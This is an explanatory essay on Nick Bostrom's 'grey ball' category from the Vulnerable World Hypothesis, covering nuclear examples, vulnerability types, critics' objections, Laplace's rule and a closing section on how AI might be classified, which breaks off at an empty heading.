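# "Grey ball": Nick Bostrom's term for inventions that are mixed blessings

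## What the three colours mean and where grey ends

The term "grey ball" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and nobody can put one back, because people cannot un-invent things. A ball's colour stands for its effect on the civilisation that draws it. White balls are beneficial. Grey balls (spelled "gray" in the article) are "moderately harmful ones and mixed blessings". A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default.

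Bostrom counts most of the balls drawn so far as white and the rest as various shades of grey. He judges their total effect overwhelmingly positive, noting that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years and that incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. In an endnote he grants that the balance for animals is harder to assess because of factory farming. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful or wise with technology.

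Bostrom uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes, so a way of organising people can have a colour just as a machine can. He uses "black" more narrowly, for a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, and Bostrom allows that this could count as a black-ball event for those societies, although they had not invented the ships and weapons. He finds no civilisation that its own technology destroyed, apart from a few possible local cases such as Easter Island, whose people may have brought on their own collapse by felling their forests.

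### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom uses the colours to explain his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is, in short, that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, he hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

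That condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. There is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. The words "by default" in the definition of a black ball refer to this condition, so a ball is black if it wrecks a world policed and governed about as loosely as ours. Bostrom's general remedies, intensive surveillance and strong global governance, are ways of leaving the condition.

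Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. For comparison, he notes that the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War together killed less than half that share of the world's population. He adds that the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and that most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

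Bostrom also sketches a version of the hypothesis that sets the bar at human extinction. He chose the lower bar because he wanted to know when the dangers of the default condition would outweigh reasonable objections to very drastic countermeasures, and a catastrophe well short of extinction seemed enough for that. The lower bar doesn't quite fit his opening definition, in which a black ball "destroys" civilisation, because a world that had lost 15 per cent of its people would still have a civilisation of some kind. But in the rest of the article he calls a technology black once it crosses the lower bar, so that is where grey ends.

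In the 2019 TED interview *How civilization could destroy itself*, Anderson and Bostrom discussed how likely doom is. Bostrom called the threshold where grey ends "just a definitional matter"; moving it also changes the probability. In the article, he does not argue that the hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

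### What Bostrom has meant by "grey"

Bostrom uses "gray" in only three passages of the 2019 article. The opening definition covers both moderately harmful inventions, which may have no benefit, and mixed blessings, which have a real one. Modern farming is an example of a mixed blessing. According to RealClearBooks' *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), some of the techniques that prevented the mass starvation Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 also eroded soil and contributed to climate change, which brings drought.

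Bostrom explains that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of hard-to-produce material, and concludes, "We pulled out a gray ball that time." He later writes that restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure is a great way to mitigate some "(gray-ball) threats", but that it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. So a grey ball can be a threat, and sometimes a serious one, which the phrase "mixed blessings" does little to convey.

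Two years later, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe defined grey balls differently, as a mix of good and bad "whose net effect is difficult to estimate". The phrase "moderately harmful" is gone, and the difficulty of estimating the net effect is new. They still call nuclear weapons grey and treat the hypothesis as an open question.

The two wordings can classify the same invention differently, because the 2019 wording is about what an invention does and the 2021 wording is partly about how much we know. Suppose a poison has no use except killing, and kills a few thousand people and never more. It is grey in the 2019 sense, because its harm is moderate. It is hard to place in the 2021 sense, because it isn't beneficial, it doesn't destroy civilisation, and nobody has trouble estimating its net effect. Now suppose an invention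 has large benefits and large harms, and economists learn to weigh them with confidence and find that the benefits easily outweigh the harms. It remains a mixed blessing under the 2019 wording, but better accounting could turn it white under the 2021 wording, even though the invention itself hasn't changed. The 2021 wording was probably only meant to put the idea more simply for a general magazine. The 2019 wording is still the better one to work with, since it can at least be checked against deaths and losses.

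A grey ball does harm by definition, so grey does not mean "neutral" in either version. That reading comes from the press, where The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) described most of the balls as gray and defined gray as neutral. Bostrom thinks most are white.

### Easy nukes

The thought experiment behind the nuclear verdict starts with the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened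 if they had found, for example, that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

In this history, if Szilard keeps his reasons to himself, his colleagues will go on publishing, and if he explains them, he spreads the secret. Even if he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, some of the physicists who have lost their field work out why. Spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it independently. Governments can try to confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces remain scattered everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens blow up many cities.

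Bostrom describes two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, people abandon their cities and give up glass and electricity, and the authorities use informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions to keep the materials out of private hands. In the other, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to assemble a bomb, and any civilisation that later recovers will be able to regain the same knowledge.

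A real atomic bomb is as explosive as the imaginary one, but fewer people can make it. Enriching uranium or breeding plutonium takes centrifuges or reactors and a great deal of energy, which creates a bottleneck that governments can monitor. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed to have ever possessed one. He gives part of the credit to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts, but these could work only because the material is so hard to produce, which is why he classes the bomb as grey.

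Chris Anderson, who conducted the TED interview, doubted that luck had much to do with it. He suggested that if nuclear explosions were easy to trigger, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom answered that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. The answer seems right. Batteries and sheets of glass don't arrange themselves into a bomb, so physicists in the 1930s could not have inferred from the Earth's long, quiet geological history whether a kitchen-table bomb was possible.

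### Ways to be black

Ease of use is only one way in which a technology could turn out black. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it.
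- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many ordinary actors gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk, so that people who use it in good faith devastate civilisation by accident.

Scarce uranium protects the world only from the Type-1 danger, and nuclear weapons came close to being a black ball in other ways. In the TED interview, Bostrom described them as "very close" to a Type-2a black ball. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces, especially missile submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, which weakened the case for attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have feared that waiting meant annihilation. An accidental catastrophe was also conceivable. Before the first test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated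 whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, their successors expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation.

For Type-1 vulnerabilities, the boundary between grey and black depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage one attack does. The more damage one attack does, the less easy it needs to be for the technology to count as black. Bostrom compares two equally difficult cases. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and this might not amount to a civilisational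 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", an equally skilled team spends a year producing a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. One success anywhere would be enough to bring down civilisation, and Bostrom expects that this would probably happen within a few years.

Under this rule, a technology that does only moderate harm per incident can still be black if it is so easy to use that hundreds of incidents follow. For grey balls, "moderately harmful" must therefore refer to the total harm a technology does once it is released.

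A made-up example shows where the line runs. Take a world of 8.2 billion people and suppose that one in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. (Bostrom finds it plausible that the share is higher.) Give everyone access to a weapon that kills 200,000 people, and let each member of the residual use it once:

- 8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 attackers
- 8,200 × 200,000 = 1.64 billion deaths

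The weapon exceeds the threshold of 1.23 billion deaths, which is 15 per cent of 8.2 billion people, so it is a black ball. A version that is harder to build might be accessible to only one person in a thousand. If people in the residual are no more likely than anyone else to have access, about 8 of them would use it and kill 1.6 million people, or 0.02 per cent of humanity. By this test that version is a grey ball, even though each person who has it could kill as many people as before.

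The size of the population doesn't affect the result, because the share of humanity killed is the share of people in the residual, times the share with access, times the deaths per attack. With the other numbers as above, the weapon stops being black once fewer than three people in four have access. This crude calculation assumes that every attack succeeds, that no two attackers hit the same city, and that each attacker makes only one attempt. It also leaves out the economic half of Bostrom's threshold.

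The example also makes halving the residual look more effective than it would generally be. Halving the number of would-be attackers in the example reduces the deaths to 820 million, which makes the weapon grey. But Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk in general by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the next such weapon would be. If an average individual can kill at least a million people with it, he considers one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone roughly equally likely as the true figure. Over a range of three or four powers of ten, a factor of two changes the colour only in a narrow band of cases.

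### Too bad for grey, not bad enough for black

Bostrom's definitions leave a gap between "moderately harmful" and "destroys civilisation", and many possible outcomes fall into it. Suppose an invention kills 5 per cent of humanity but does no lasting damage to the world economy. That is 410 million people at today's population, and as a share of humanity it is of the same order as both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. No ordinary speaker would call that moderate, yet it is only a third of the death toll needed to meet Bostrom's threshold for destroying civilisation.

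The natural fix is to treat grey as everything that does real harm but falls short of devastation. Bostrom's phrase "various shades" leaves room for this, and so does his description of nuclear weapons as grey. But grey then covers everything from soil erosion to a billion deaths, so someone who knows that an invention is grey knows very little about how bad it is. The upper limit also depends on when drastic countermeasures are worth it, which has little to do with where harm stops being moderate. Someone who preferred the extinction version of the hypothesis would have to call even worse things grey.

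Nuclear weapons raise a different difficulty, about likelihood. In an endnote, Bostrom cites a recent estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. It seems strange to call a technology a mixed blessing if it was more likely than not to lead to such a war.

It comes from Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, who modelled several routes to nuclear war. For each route, he guessed how likely a trigger was, then revised the guess to reflect what did and did not happen, using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence. For the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he averaged President Kennedy's reported odds, between one in three and even, with the 1 per cent estimate of Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and got 21.3 per cent. Because the crisis passed without a major military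 provocation, he lowered the figure to 11.5 per cent. He then treated all the other Cold War crises together as equivalent to a second Cuban missile crisis, which also passed without war, and arrived at 14.3 per cent for the two combined.

Lundgren estimates that false alarms and other mishaps added a 34.9 per cent risk of nuclear war over the Cold War. Much of this comes from one night in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm on a gut feeling. Without that night, the estimate for mishaps drops to 14.6 per cent.

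Crises and mishaps combine to 44.3 per cent, which Lundgren calls the incurred risk because it counts dangers that actually arose. His other total, the expected risk, is 60.9 per cent. It adds the chance of a conventional world war turning nuclear and allows for crises and mishaps that might have occurred with worse luck. Bostrom's "below 50 per cent" fits only the expected risk, which leaves a 39 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. The incurred risk leaves a chance of about 56 per cent.

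Neither number is reliable. Lundgren's expected risk came to 16.4 per cent when he halved or doubled all ten of his main assumptions in the optimistic direction, and 94.7 per cent when he did so in the pessimistic direction. Bostrom mentions scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability was very low throughout. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* raises the more basic objection that Bayesian methods help a person adjust a subjective guess, but there is no way to decide between one person's guess and another's. That objection applies to averaging Kennedy's estimate with Bundy's.

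Even if Lundgren is right, the bomb can still count as grey on Bostrom's definitions. The hypothesis requires devastation to be "extremely likely", and six chances in ten is less than that. Not every nuclear war would have crossed the threshold either. Lundgren puts the average Cold War population at 3.9 billion, so 15 per cent would have been 585 million. One war he considers kills 300 million, too few deaths to qualify, though it might have qualified through economic collapse. Another is followed by a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun and harvests fail, and kills 3 billion, about five times the threshold.

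This defence works better over a few decades than permanently, because the hypothesis has no time limit. Lundgren's expected risk is equivalent to 2.1 per cent a year. If that rate had continued for a century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would have reached about 88 per cent, and "extremely likely" would be a reasonable description. There is no reason to think the rate has stayed constant, and Lundgren assumes that part of the danger vanished with the Cold War. But nuclear weapons still exist, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a realistic possibility of high-intensity conventional war between nuclear-armed states, given US tensions with China, Russia and North Korea. It warns that hundreds of millions of lives could then depend on preventing escalation.

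## Whether an invention has a fixed colour

The risk of nuclear war can change from year to year while the bomb stays the same, so the bomb's colour must depend on more than its design. Bostrom's definition allows for this, because the words "by default" refer to the state of the world, not the invention. Some of his critics go further and think inventions change one another's colours, and one thinks civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball.

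### Why judge by the default?

An invention's colour is like a prognosis for an untreated illness. An infection that usually kills people who get no antibiotics is deadly, even if one patient takes antibiotics and recovers. Similarly, a black ball is still black if the civilisation that draws it survives by policing itself much more tightly. Bostrom calls this "stabilising" the world, and stresses that his hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed.

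Judging an invention's colour by the default lets people discuss how dangerous it is before they agree on what to do about it. If the colour took the eventual response into account, people who trust regulators would call a dangerous invention grey and people who don't would call it black, even if they agreed on how dangerous it was.

Bostrom warns policymakers not to assume that the world can manage any downside of a technology after its invention. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) admits that he held a similar view for most of his life. He thought that society should ban harmful products such as leaded petrol and asbestos, but leave alone the basic research that made them possible. This works if every ball is white or grey, because people can ban a product after they see the harm, but after a black ball it may be too late.

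Nielsen also imagines a planet where fire is a black ball. The air is carbon dioxide, which smothers flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. The sand is made of magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. One day a chemist makes a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example doesn't need much more. Fire is a mixed blessing on Earth, so an invention's colour depends on its setting.

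### Black for whom?

An invention's colour also describes its effect on a particular group of people. Ocean-going ships made Europeans richer but were arguably a black ball for many indigenous societies. Bostrom adds that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans to extinction. We count those tools as white balls because we are descended mainly from the people who had them.

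Bostrom's threshold misses such losses because it is set at 15 per cent of the world's population. A people who make up 1 per cent of humanity could die out, and the deaths would still be only one fifteenth of the number needed to make the ball black. That is a reasonable way to count when the question is whether global civilisation survives. But it means "grey" can describe an invention that is white for most people and black for a few, so anyone who uses the word should be ready to say whose losses they are counting.

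### Balls that recolour one another

One online commenter has proposed that each draw changes the balls still in the urn, with protective white balls lightening the grey and black ones. A century of medical advances, for instance, has lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic. The commenter feared that people who took the original urn metaphor literally would think a black ball was inevitable and restrict science more than they should.

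Nielsen agrees that the destructive power of a technology is "not purely intrinsic". Whether a new pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems make antibodies against it. Fire is easier to live with where people have fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and suitable laws. He concludes that assessments should cover a whole set of technologies, along with the way people govern them.

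Bostrom can accept most of this, since he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In the "easy nukes" story, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass and metal. It closes if people find an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilisation regresses so far that nobody can cause them, though ready-made bombs might outlast the factories. His formal hypothesis also refers to "a set of capabilities" rather than a single invention, so it can still hold if colours depend on combinations of inventions.

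But recolouring can also make things worse. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, data processing and drones threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. These advances could darken the nuclear ball, which humanity drew in the 1940s, without being black themselves. Some balls may be impossible to lighten. Bostrom suspects there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons, and he considers it possible that destruction will keep its advantage over protection even when technology is about as advanced as it can get.

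So the objection shows that inventions have no fixed colour, but it gives no general reason for optimism. An invention can still have a colour at a given date, based on what it would do by default if it arrived then, and its colour this year might be different from its colour in thirty years.

### The amended urn

If the date of an invention matters, it might help to change the order in which inventions arrive. This approach, called differential technological development, means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first or soon afterwards. Bostrom recommends it, but points out that it makes no sense in his original urn metaphor, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise and so nobody can tell which one to delay. Drawing more slowly would delay the protective inventions along with the dangerous ones.

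Bostrom therefore amends the metaphor by giving the balls textures that are correlated with their colours, so that people get some idea of what they are about to pull out. Laser isotope separation, a potentially cheaper way to enrich uranium, is a ball with a worrying texture. He also ties some of the balls together with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along. DNA synthesis machines are useful in themselves, but they would make some dangerous work easier, and he advises people to think twice before speeding them up.

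The urn is also "highly tubular", because some inventions have to come before others, which limits how far anyone can rearrange the order. A society is unlikely to use both jet planes and flint axes, for example. Finally, Bostrom replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for gold, glory and citations. One scientist who holds back will probably not keep a ball in the urn for ever, but may delay its removal.

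Delaying a dangerous technology even briefly can save many lives in expectation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a technology brings a 1 per cent chance of devastation each month until a defence is in place, and that the defence will be ready 24 months after the technology arrives. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4 per cent. If one laboratory's restraint delays the technology by a month without delaying the defence, the gap shrinks to 23 months and the risk falls to 20.6 per cent. With 1.23 billion lives at stake (Bostrom's threshold at today's population), that saves nearly 10 million lives in expectation. Bostrom also argues that short delays can matter, though without the arithmetic, in answer to scientists who say that somebody else will make the discovery if they don't. He adds that if a scientist's work really had no effect on when a discovery was made, it would be a waste of time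 and money.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that the textures reveal little beyond a technology's most immediate effects. If nuclear war kills billions, he argues, quantum mechanics will have turned out to be a black ball, and nobody could have predicted that at the time. This seems to assign the colour to the wrong ball. In Bostrom's amended urn, quantum mechanics is a ball with a long string that leads to a dangerous one. But Tabarrok is right that it is hard to trace where a long string leads.

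He also doubts that governments can sort the balls accurately. Clumsy regulators will block many inventions at once, including some protective ones. Bans also mostly affect the people who obey them. If the United States or the UN banned laser enrichment, companies such as GE and Hitachi would stop developing it for power stations, while North Korea or Iran might carry on. These are good arguments against broad bans, but weaker ones against choosing to work on protective technologies. Tabarrok himself thinks that individual researchers and funders should try to tell good directions from bad.

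### Drawing faster

Tabarrok's more surprising claim is that faster progress can reduce the danger even if nobody can feel any textures. He assumes that every black ball has its own antidote, another technology that disarms it. The antidote to easy nukes might be blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles that let people live very spread out.

If an urn contains only a black ball and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time will get the black one first half the time, but they are safe if they draw both at once. Tabarrok argues that, in general, the more balls people draw at once, the better the chance that an antidote arrives no later than the danger.

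That is correct on his assumptions, but the benefit is small in a larger urn. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people draw *k* balls at a time. The chance that both come out in the same handful is (*k* − 1)/99, and otherwise the black ball comes first half the time. The risk of drawing the black ball first is 50 per cent when people draw singly, 45 per cent when they draw ten at a time, and still 25 per cent when they draw fifty. More black balls raise the risk. With three, each with its own antidote, people who draw singly have only a one in eight chance of getting every antidote before its black ball.

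Tabarrok's argument about speed is better. Civilisation may survive for a while after it draws a black ball, and its chances then depend on how long it has to wait for the antidote. Suppose the black ball would arrive in 20 years and the antidote in 30. If all research goes twice as fast, they arrive in 10 and 15 years, and the dangerous period shrinks from ten years to five.

A reader objected, in a comment on the essay, that an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. A single use of a dangerous technology in one place may be enough to cause harm, while a protective technology may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok had suggested that settling other planets would protect humanity from small groups that could alter a planet's atmosphere, but that protection would begin only once people lived on those planets. In the example above, suppose that deploying the antidote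 takes five years, however fast the research goes. The dangerous period is then 15 years at the old speed and 10 at the new one, so doubling the speed of research removes only a third of it. If the black ball and the antidote arrive together, the world is still in danger for five years.

Tabarrok replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball when both arrive together. Against a virus that costs five dollars per infection, that might mean a vaccine at a dollar a dose. This definition answers the objection but makes his other assumption, that every black ball has an antidote, much harder to believe. It is plausible that most dangers have some remedy, but much less plausible that they all have one cheap and quick enough to work from the first day. He also supports the assumption by arguing that there is at most about one black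 ball for every 500 million white ones, but the number of white balls doesn't help if none of them works against the black one.

The deployment problem would matter most in a period of very rapid invention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a "technology explosion", possibly caused by AI, would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although technology can also protect against such risks. In Tabarrok's model of speed, dangerous periods would begin more often but end sooner, and the yearly risk would stay about the same. A lasting rise would suggest that defences were falling behind.

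A remedy for a dangerous invention can itself be dangerous. Institutional designs also count as balls, as does the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses, which Tabarrok thinks would be a very dangerous one. Tabarrok observes that states caused the disasters closest to Bostrom's threshold, and that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people. Bostrom accepts that a world government with a bad enough ideology could end political progress permanently.

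### A pile of white and grey balls

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* suggests that white and grey balls could bring down civilisation simply by accumulating, whereas both sides so far have assumed that the danger comes from an identifiable black ball. Each new technology tends to depend on others, and Manheim argues that if people keep choosing efficiency over robustness, the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will approach certainty.

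His basic model is a system that needs all its parts. If part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, independently of the others, the whole system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

With ten parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing. With a hundred such parts, the chance is 63 per cent, although each part is just as reliable.

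Manheim's example is farming. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, the factories that make them, and remote servers that help schedule watering. Farms often all depend on the same systems, so a failure can hit all of them at once. Companies may not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

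Going back is difficult, because people scrap the old machines and the workers who knew the old methods retire. Companies also won't spend enough on resilience, because a company that goes bankrupt doesn't pay for the damage its failure does to everyone else. Manheim thinks moderate spending could even make matters worse, because if failures become rare but don't stop, people will build larger and more tightly connected systems before the next one.

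Manheim says his hypothesis fails if new technologies start to favour robustness in all critical systems, if resources become so abundant that spare capacity costs almost nothing, or if engineers learn to spot weaknesses in advance. He also acknowledges that computer networks fit his view poorly, since engineers designed them to survive failures and they are not especially fragile. Collapse also requires that there are no simpler systems to fall back on, and that failures spread or occur together. These conditions could all be met, but "approaches certainty" is a strong claim for an outcome that depends on so many of them.

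It seems that one can judge the colour of every invention correctly and still be wrong about the whole collection. A defender of the urn might say that one of the balls must be black, perhaps the last one that people added before the collapse, but that ball could be a piece of accounting software that would have done no harm if people had added it earlier. Manheim regards his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's, since both predict devastation by default. But he recommends more research into technologies that promote resilience, because catching people with murderous motives would do nothing about a fragile supply chain.

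### What a safe record proves

Nobody has drawn a black ball so far. A rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century can be used to test whether this means that black balls must be very rare, if they exist at all.

Start with no idea what share *p* of the balls is black, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* safe draws in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 1/(*n* + 1). Likewise, the chance of *n* + *m* safe draws is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are all safe, given that the first *n* were. Subtract that from one, and the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is

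*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After *n* safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2). When *n* is 1,000, this is about 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 50 per cent. A long safe record is therefore much more reassuring about the next draw than about a future with as many draws as the past.

*A toy model for technological existential risk* applies this rule to the coming century, with black balls that cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on what counts as one draw:

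| One draw is | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1770 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The urn model gives no basis for choosing which row to use, so it can't produce a trustworthy number. The post warns that it may be a naive use of both Laplace's rule and the urn. Its more modest conclusion is sound. If people invent far more in the next century than they ever have before, the safe record so far is weak evidence that they will get through it.

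The starting assumption matters just as much. Laplace's rule gives practically no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls. After 1,000 safe draws, it puts the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 at 50 per cent. If you start instead with even odds that there are no black balls, and treat every other share as equally likely, the chance is 0.05 per cent. If you keep the even odds but assume that any black balls make up one in 10,000, the chance is about 4.5 per cent.

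The rule also wrongly treats all draws as alike. A society that understands nuclear physics can reach parts of the urn that a society of potters cannot. Nielsen points out that people usually find dangerous weapons because they have learned enough to know where to look, which suggests that later draws are more dangerous. However, the economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. According to Sandberg, the lethality of weapons rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is decent evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weak evidence against a sudden jump. "Easy nukes" would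 have been such a jump, with no trend beforehand.

Finally, only survivors can look back on a safe record. If a thousand civilisations each had a 50 per cent chance of going extinct during their first 1,000 draws, about 500 would survive, and the historians in every one would find that nobody had ever drawn a black ball. This problem is less serious for black balls as Bostrom defines them, because a disaster at his threshold would leave up to 85 per cent of people alive to remember it. It is serious for extinction, where the evidence has to come from outside human history. Bostrom suggests that other species may have drawn black balls, if evolutionary adaptations count as inventions. Biologists have studied whether some changes that were advantageous at first later led to extinction, such as the evolution of inbred societies in some spiders and self-fertilisation in some flowering plants.

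## Which colour artificial intelligence has been given

In his 2019 article, Bostrom describes artificial intelligence both as a possible source of black balls and as a tool for containing them, but he doesn't give AI as a whole a colour. Other writers come closer, but they disagree. Some treat AI as grey, some think superintelligence is black, and some think nobody can know its colour until it exists. Others think AI is less like a ball than like a way of drawing balls from the urn faster.

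### AI in Bostrom's article

Bostrom names AI, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones, among the advances that might create a "safe first strike", in which powerful states gain by attacking first. He also lists AI among the technologies that could undermine nuclear deterrence, so it could make nuclear weapons a darker ball.

In an endnote, Bostrom describes a danger that needs no attacker. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed another ten years to be certain. They would have wanted to wait, but feared that Hitler might not. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, could put a leading developer in the same position. The developer would have to choose between launching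 its system before it was safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

He classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability, even though the disaster would be an accident. This applies if the developers would all wait if they could coordinate, because the race then causes the disaster. If they would still go ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks, the vulnerability is Type-0.

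Bostrom also describes AI as a tool that could help a state contain other black balls, and as a possible part of one. In his example of containment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what each wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. In another endnote, he imagines rulers using an AI police force to crush any revolt and robots to replace workers, which would remove two of the things that now restrain them from killing their own people. He adds that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, because they could keep power without it and would have plenty of wealth to share.

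### A general tool with mixed effects

No researcher or official seems to have explicitly called AI a grey ball, and even commentators tend only to imply it, although grey seems the obvious colour for a technology that already does a great deal of good and some harm. *It's the end of the world as we know It*, a post on The Lens, the technology blog of the law firm Slaughter and May, comes closest. It describes grey balls as technologies that do good or harm depending on their use or side effects. It then warns that misusing AI could cause significant damage and that underusing it could waste much of its potential for good.

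However, a technology with mixed effects isn't necessarily a grey ball, because a black ball can have large benefits too. The device in "easy nukes" would soon have destroyed civilisation even if it had also supplied cheap electricity. AI's benefits to medicine or science are therefore no evidence that it isn't black. Its colour depends on whether its harms would stay below Bostrom's threshold by default.

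The word "AI" also covers too many things to have one colour. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses it only as a catchall. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that can quickly learn to match an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that can learn to do far better. According to the Slaughter and May post, today's systems are unlikely to have a greater impact than nuclear fission, but it is easy to imagine that later ones could.

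A spam filter could therefore be white, a chatbot grey and a superintelligence black, and much of the dispute over whether AI is grey or black disappears once people say which system they mean. They may still disagree about how closely these inventions are linked, because people who improve today's chatbots may also be helping to create superintelligence. The gap between the two may be short. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, will start in 2027. If so, the colour of today's systems is a poor guide to the colour of the systems they lead to.

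### Superintelligence as a black ball

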